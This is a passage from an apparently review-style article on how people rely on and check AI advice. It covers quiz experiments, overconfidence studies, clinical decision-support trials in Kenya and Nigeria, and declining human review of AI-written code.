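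Such quick reactions were not typical. The researchers estimate that 73% of muting decisions came later than ideal and only 18% came too early. Eight of the nine teams still scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI partners on. Teams also tended to pick the better systems. At the in-person tournament, the correlation between a system's popularity and the points it earned was 0.76, although for only eight systems.

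On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with explanations and confidence ratings, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.6% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI partner was right 59.2% of the time. Their final answers were right 81.4% of the time, a clear case of complementary performance. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.5%.

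A researcher watched recordings to identify what teams went by when they revised an answer:

| Basis for the revised answer | Share of revisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the AIs | 54.8% | 100% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| An AI's explanation | 4.4% | 85.7% |
| An AI's stated confidence | 2.2% | 52.3% |
| An AI's reputation | 2.0% | 69.2% |
| No clear basis | 1.5% | 31.2% |

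These figures don't show that one method is better than another, since the AIs probably agreed mostly on easier questions. But a separate analysis found that when the players and the AIs disagreed, choosing an answer by the AIs' stated confidence was little better than chance.

The main reason seems to be that the systems rated their confidence on different scales. Some produced an answer and a confidence rating in a single step, while another adjusted its confidence in a separate step. Higher ratings were informative within a single system, but 90% from one system didn't mean the same as 90% from another. When a question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The questions on which systems disagree also exclude the easy ones they all get right, where high confidence is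 usually justified.

### What the 60.7% figure measures

In the paper, players kept a wrong first answer in 60.7% of the cases where one AI gave the same wrong answer and the other AI gave the right one. This under-reliance rate compares with only a few percent overall.

It also rests on few cases. A chart in the appendix appears to show 18 of 25, or 72%, and with 25 cases the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. (The chart's percentages are a hundred times too large, but the counts make sense after correcting for this.) The paper's introduction gives a different figure, 57.6%.

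The researchers attribute the result to confirmation bias, but keeping an answer that one AI supported was usually the right decision. The same chart appears to include 184 cases in which the players were right at first and exactly one AI agreed with them. Adding the 25 cases above gives 209 in which one AI agreed with the players, the other disagreed, and either the players or the other AI had the right answer. The players' first answer was right in 88% of these cases.

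The players were also selective about changing their answers. They changed a wrong answer in 7 of 25 cases and a right one in only 3 of 184, a d′ of about 1.6. These counts are small, but they suggest that the high rate of under-reliance mostly resulted from a sensible policy of usually keeping their own answers.

### Did the teams learn?

Teams seem to have become better at choosing between their AI partners. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one more often as the rounds went on, rising from 27.1% to 87.5% of cases. Some of this rise may not be due to learning. Weaker teams had dropped out by the knockout rounds at the end of the tournaments, and the rules for choosing partners gave the remaining teams a better chance of getting the AIs they wanted. The topics also changed from round to round.

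Teams still had room to improve at judging explanations. In 90 choices between two AI explanations, players tended to prefer the one that contained quotation marks or resembled the question's wording, but these features were poor indicators of whether the answer was right. GPT-4o's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question was a better indicator. Citing specific clues as evidence was one of the few features associated with both correct answers and players' choices.

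### Misjudging your own results

The doctor in the invented example also had to know how accurate she was without the AI, and using one can make that harder to judge. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice with AI help can produce work that looks like an expert's, so good results are weak evidence of the user's own ability.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 law-school admission problems with ChatGPT. Participants had to consult it at least once per problem. Afterwards, they estimated their own score, the score ChatGPT would have achieved alone, and the score they would have achieved without it:

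| | Average estimate (of 20) | Actual average (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Person alone | 11.6 | 9.5 |

(The last figure comes from a different group, which had taken the test without AI in an earlier study.)

Participants overestimated their own score by 3.5 points and ChatGPT's by 4, so overrating ChatGPT could explain most of their overestimate of their own results. Their average confidence in individual answers was only slightly higher for right answers (82%) than for wrong ones (77%). People with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21).

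Fernandes and colleagues also conclude that AI use removes the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of the least able people to overestimate themselves most. They base this on a statistical model that separates a general tendency to overestimate from random error in people's self-assessments. In the raw averages, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated its results by more than the highest-scoring group did (4.5 points versus 1.7).

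*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that AI users still overestimated their scores in a second study, which had 452 participants and offered a bonus for accurate estimates. A lack of motivation therefore probably wasn't the main problem. The later experiment with reasoning summaries and full traces also found overestimation in every group. However, people overestimate themselves without AI too, especially if they are bad at a task. These results are better evidence that AI users misjudge their performance than that AI causes the misjudgment.

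Explanations may help people judge their own ability. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn and colleagues had 149 German estate agents predict apartment prices and 200 finance and insurance professionals predict whether borrowers would repay loans. For each case, participants chose whether to make the prediction themselves or leave it to an AI, without seeing the AI's answer. A randomly chosen group first saw charts of how the AI generally weighed each feature, along with three examples.

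The explanations brought people's confidence closer to their actual ability. Participants who saw them also left more cases to the AI and chose those cases better. This happened only when the AI's approach differed from their own. The difference made overconfident people less sure of themselves. For example, a loan officer might notice that the AI gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client, and realize that she may be bad at assessing new clients.

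Participants achieved this without any feedback between cases. But when the AI's approach differs from a person's own, that person has good reason for self-doubt only if the AI's approach is better. A badly biased model could also make people less confident, and they would then let it make decisions they should have made themselves.

### Adding money and feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants answered seven trick questions, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Most could choose to consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the others, always with a short rationale.

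In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with access scored 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened it for about half of the questions, and followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time when they did. That figure overstates its influence, since many people would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. The 14-point drop in accuracy when the chatbot was wrong is better evidence of harm. People with access were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

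The third experiment tested whether people would become more selective. Of its 450 participants, 238 received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
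| Followed right answers after opening the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong answers after opening the chatbot | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Unlike many of the aids tested in other experiments, bonuses and feedback clearly helped people who consulted the chatbot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But they probably didn't teach people where the chatbot fails, because its errors were spread randomly over the questions and no type of question was a warning sign. People who got bonuses and feedback also did much better on the question without the chatbot, which suggests that they were thinking harder or had realized that the obvious answers were traps. They could then recognize more of the chatbot's errors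 because they more often knew the right answer.

The benefit was also limited. Even with bonuses and feedback, people were 19 percentage points less accurate when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. The gap in accuracy between questions the chatbot got right and those it got wrong hardly changed, from 38 points to 36.

Shaw and Nave always combined the bonus with the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The bonus could make people more careful from the first question, while feedback can help only after they have received some. Giving some people only the bonus and others only the feedback would show which one mattered. Tracking their choices from question to question would show whether they learned.

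### How often work provides these lessons

The clearest learning took place in the assembly-line game. Workers saw the result of every decision, the AI's errors followed a simple pattern, and the AI stayed the same throughout. Few jobs offer all three conditions. A bank never finds out whether a borrower it turned down would have repaid. If a doctor and an AI both miss a clot and the patient later goes to another hospital, the doctor may never learn of the mistake. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites earlier reviews that link a lack of feedback and a poor understanding of AI's limits to shallow self-evaluation.

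Good feedback takes some effort to create. The doctor could write down her own diagnosis before reading the AI's, then compare both with the scan. This would show her how accurate she and the AI each are, which she can't learn from the results of their joint decisions alone.

Accurate systems also make few errors for people to learn from. Suppose an AI is right for 95% of patients overall but only 60% of those with earlier knee trouble, who make up one patient in 20. A doctor who saw 200 patients would see about ten with earlier knee trouble, and the AI would be wrong about roughly four of them. It would have a 22% chance of being right about the first three, which might convince her that it handles such patients well.

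It is unclear how much people learn from language models over long periods. The quiz sessions lasted about two hours each, and the researchers call for studies that follow users for weeks or months. A developer may also replace the model during that time, and users would then have to find out whether the new one fails at the same things.

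## What deployed systems and surveys of users show

Field studies can capture the habits people develop when they use an AI at work, which a two-hour experiment can't. The decisions affect real patients and customers, and the AI makes its own mistakes at a rate no experimenter chose. But the right answer is often unknown, and logs seldom record whether users read the AI's reasons. Researchers can therefore measure how often people follow advice more easily than whether they should have followed it.

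### Safety alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test there of AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes during a visit. At each stage, it returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, and clinicians can choose whether to open a yellow alert. A red alert opens a pop-up that they must acknowledge, but they can still leave their plan unchanged.

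Half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, chosen at random, had access to the tool. It also ran silently for the others, so the researchers knew which alerts they would have received. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 without knowing which group they came from. The error rates below are for the main period of seven weeks and follow from the published reductions:

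| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

These rates depend on the raters' judgement. When two physicians rated the same record, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

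Early in the study, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, asked respected colleagues to promote it, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% to 16%. Either increase could be due to chance. Penda also changed the software and the coaching at around the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

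The rate of unresolved alerts measures how often clinicians accept alerts, not whether they accept only the right ones. Clinicians who try to lower the rate may follow wrong alerts as well as right ones. They can also clear some alerts by writing fuller notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The raters saw only the notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care.

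The diagnosis alerts did contain useful information, however. Raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final diagnosis alert was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. Following more of these alerts would probably help on average. For the choice of tests, the alert's colour had no clear relation to errors.

After one infant died, Korom and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinician had ignored AI Consult's advice or never seen it. The infant had come in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels, and the system had issued several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. This happened early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear and the system did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

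### Were clinicians right to ignore the alerts?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested almost the same tool without extra incentives to use it. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. The researchers' estimate slightly favoured the tool after they adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, but the result is compatible with a modest benefit or none. Clinicians' notes again received better ratings with the tool.

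Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4% as neutral and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians had fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and rejected 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

That last figure covers every kind of response, so it doesn't show how many of the rejections were mistakes. But clinicians rejected 232 alerts, and the panel had doubts about only 82 of the 1,000, so at least 150 of the rejected alerts, or 65%, contained advice that the panel considered sound. The main problem in these clinics seems to have been underreliance, whereas trials with planted errors mostly look for overreliance.

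The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly, because its members hadn't examined the patients. A clinician who ignored an alert could have known something that wasn't in the notes. The totals also don't show whether clinicians followed sound alerts more often than unsound ones, which would test whether they could tell the difference. Neither study in Nairobi compared alerts with and without the stated reasons, so the effect of the reasons is unknown.

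### A second doctor who saw the same patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of private knowledge by using raters who had examined the patients themselves. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 real patients, drafted a plan for each, and could revise it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and rated the health worker's plans from before and after the feedback without being told which was which. Because the health workers' plans were never carried out, their decisions had lower stakes than in ordinary practice.

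The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction. The average numbers of suggestions made and followed give the acceptance rates:

| Subject of the suggestion | Followed if it moved towards the physician's plan | Followed if it moved away | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% | 0.43 |
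| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% | 0.08 |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% | 0.78 |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% | 0.05 |
| All | 37% | 34% | 0.10 |

Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out the helpful suggestions. This is true overall and for laboratory tests, but they did noticeably better with prescriptions and advice to patients. The overall figure is so low partly because many of the helpful suggestions concerned the history and examination, which the health workers seldom acted on. (The physician's plan is only a stand-in for the right answer, and another language model, GPT-5, classified the suggestions.)

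The physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced that share by only about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 3 points. For 59 selected patients, academic doctors who read only the records judged that the feedback had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 points. The physicians who had examined those patients saw a drop of about 4 points, which could be due to chance. The academic doctors may have understood long-term risks better, especially those of high blood pressure. But the physicians may have known things about the patients that made the changes less useful. If so, studies that rate only the records, as in Nairobi, could overstate the benefit of AI advice.

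### When nobody reads the code

Software companies keep detailed logs of who checked what. A programmer normally submits a proposed change, called a pull request, for a colleague to review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month, and according to the company's labels, AI was writing about 90% of them by the end.

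| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

About half of pull requests received human approval without a comment throughout the period. The logs don't record how carefully reviewers read those changes. Review seems to have declined because reviewers had about twice as much to read, not because they especially trusted AI-written code. Among changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to receive a human review and attracted slightly more comments.

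The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, didn't rise. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but little evidence about the quality of review. A reversion happens only if someone notices a defect and undoes the change instead of repairing it. He and colleagues point out that counting reversions leaves out many defects, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain.

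Even a perfect count of the defects that got through wouldn't measure how well people review. In an invented example, 10% of changes used to contain a serious defect, and reviewers missed 40% of those defects. Now 5% contain one, and reviewers miss 80%. The share of all changes that reach the product with a serious defect is 4% in both periods, although the reviewers have become much worse. The count could also stay low because automated reviewers catch errors that people no longer look for.

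Less reassuringly, He and colleagues estimated that at the usage levels of April 2026, developers who had adopted AI submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many changes overall. They had no records of the bugs themselves, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They found no sign that AI-written changes led to a rush of repairs within two weeks.

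Studies of public software projects give mixed evidence on how often people review AI-assisted code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for most of it.

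### What users say

He and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which more than 70% of developers reported using AI daily. That figure doesn't show how carefully they check the output. Surveys of clinicians don't match measured results well.

In Nairobi, all 36 clinicians who answered a survey about AI Consult said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. The respondents made up 63% of the clinicians who had the tool, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. In Nigeria, health workers said after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care, but the physicians who saw the same patients found little improvement.

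The Nigerian health workers reported an error by the model after only 0.5% of visits, but at the end of the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question said that its feedback had contained errors. One likely reason for the low reporting rate is that workers had to write an explanation when they reported an error after a visit. A system's log may therefore contain few complaints only because complaining takes effort.

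Researchers in medicine also rely heavily on what users say. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025. Only 57 explicitly measured trust, mostly through clinicians' own reports:

| How the study measured trust | Studies (of 57) |
|---|---|
| Ratings and other self-reports | 41 |
| Interviews and similar methods | 19 |
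| Observed behaviour, such as overriding advice | 17 |
| Calibration, such as trust when the AI was right | 6 |

Some studies used more than one method. Eleven of the 57 reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, so some of them must have concluded this without measuring calibration. About 86% of all 140 studies reported positive results, but these were often gains in speed, acceptance or accuracy on a single task. Only 11 studies focused on putting a system into practice.

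### Rarer errors and more ways to catch them

In Nairobi, the panel judged about one in 24 red alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate, a much lower error rate than in the larger experiments with clinicians. Errors this rare may be harder to notice, since people have less reason to check and less practice at spotting them, but none of these field studies tested whether rarer errors are harder to notice.

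Not all deployed advice has a low error rate. AI Consult showed red alerts only for serious problems, which probably made them more reliable than its other comments. In Nigeria, where the model commented on the whole plan, about a third of its suggestions would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

People at work can also catch an error without reading the AI's reasons. A wrong suggestion does less harm if a test reveals the mistake before treatment begins, and Penda's clinics have laboratories on site. The doctor seeing the patient with the calf problem can order a scan, ask a colleague, or tell him to come back if the leg gets worse. A programmer can run code to see whether it works. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, by contrast, the physicians could not use other diagnostic aids, and the simulated patients refused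 laboratory tests and imaging.

These checks take time, and a clinician still has to choose the right patients for them. In the first Nairobi study, clinicians with AI Consult typically spent 16.4 minutes on a visit and those without it spent 13.0, although the later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups. In Nigeria, the model's feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia. One (3.7%) was positive, compared with about 11% when the researchers tested patients with a broad range of symptoms.
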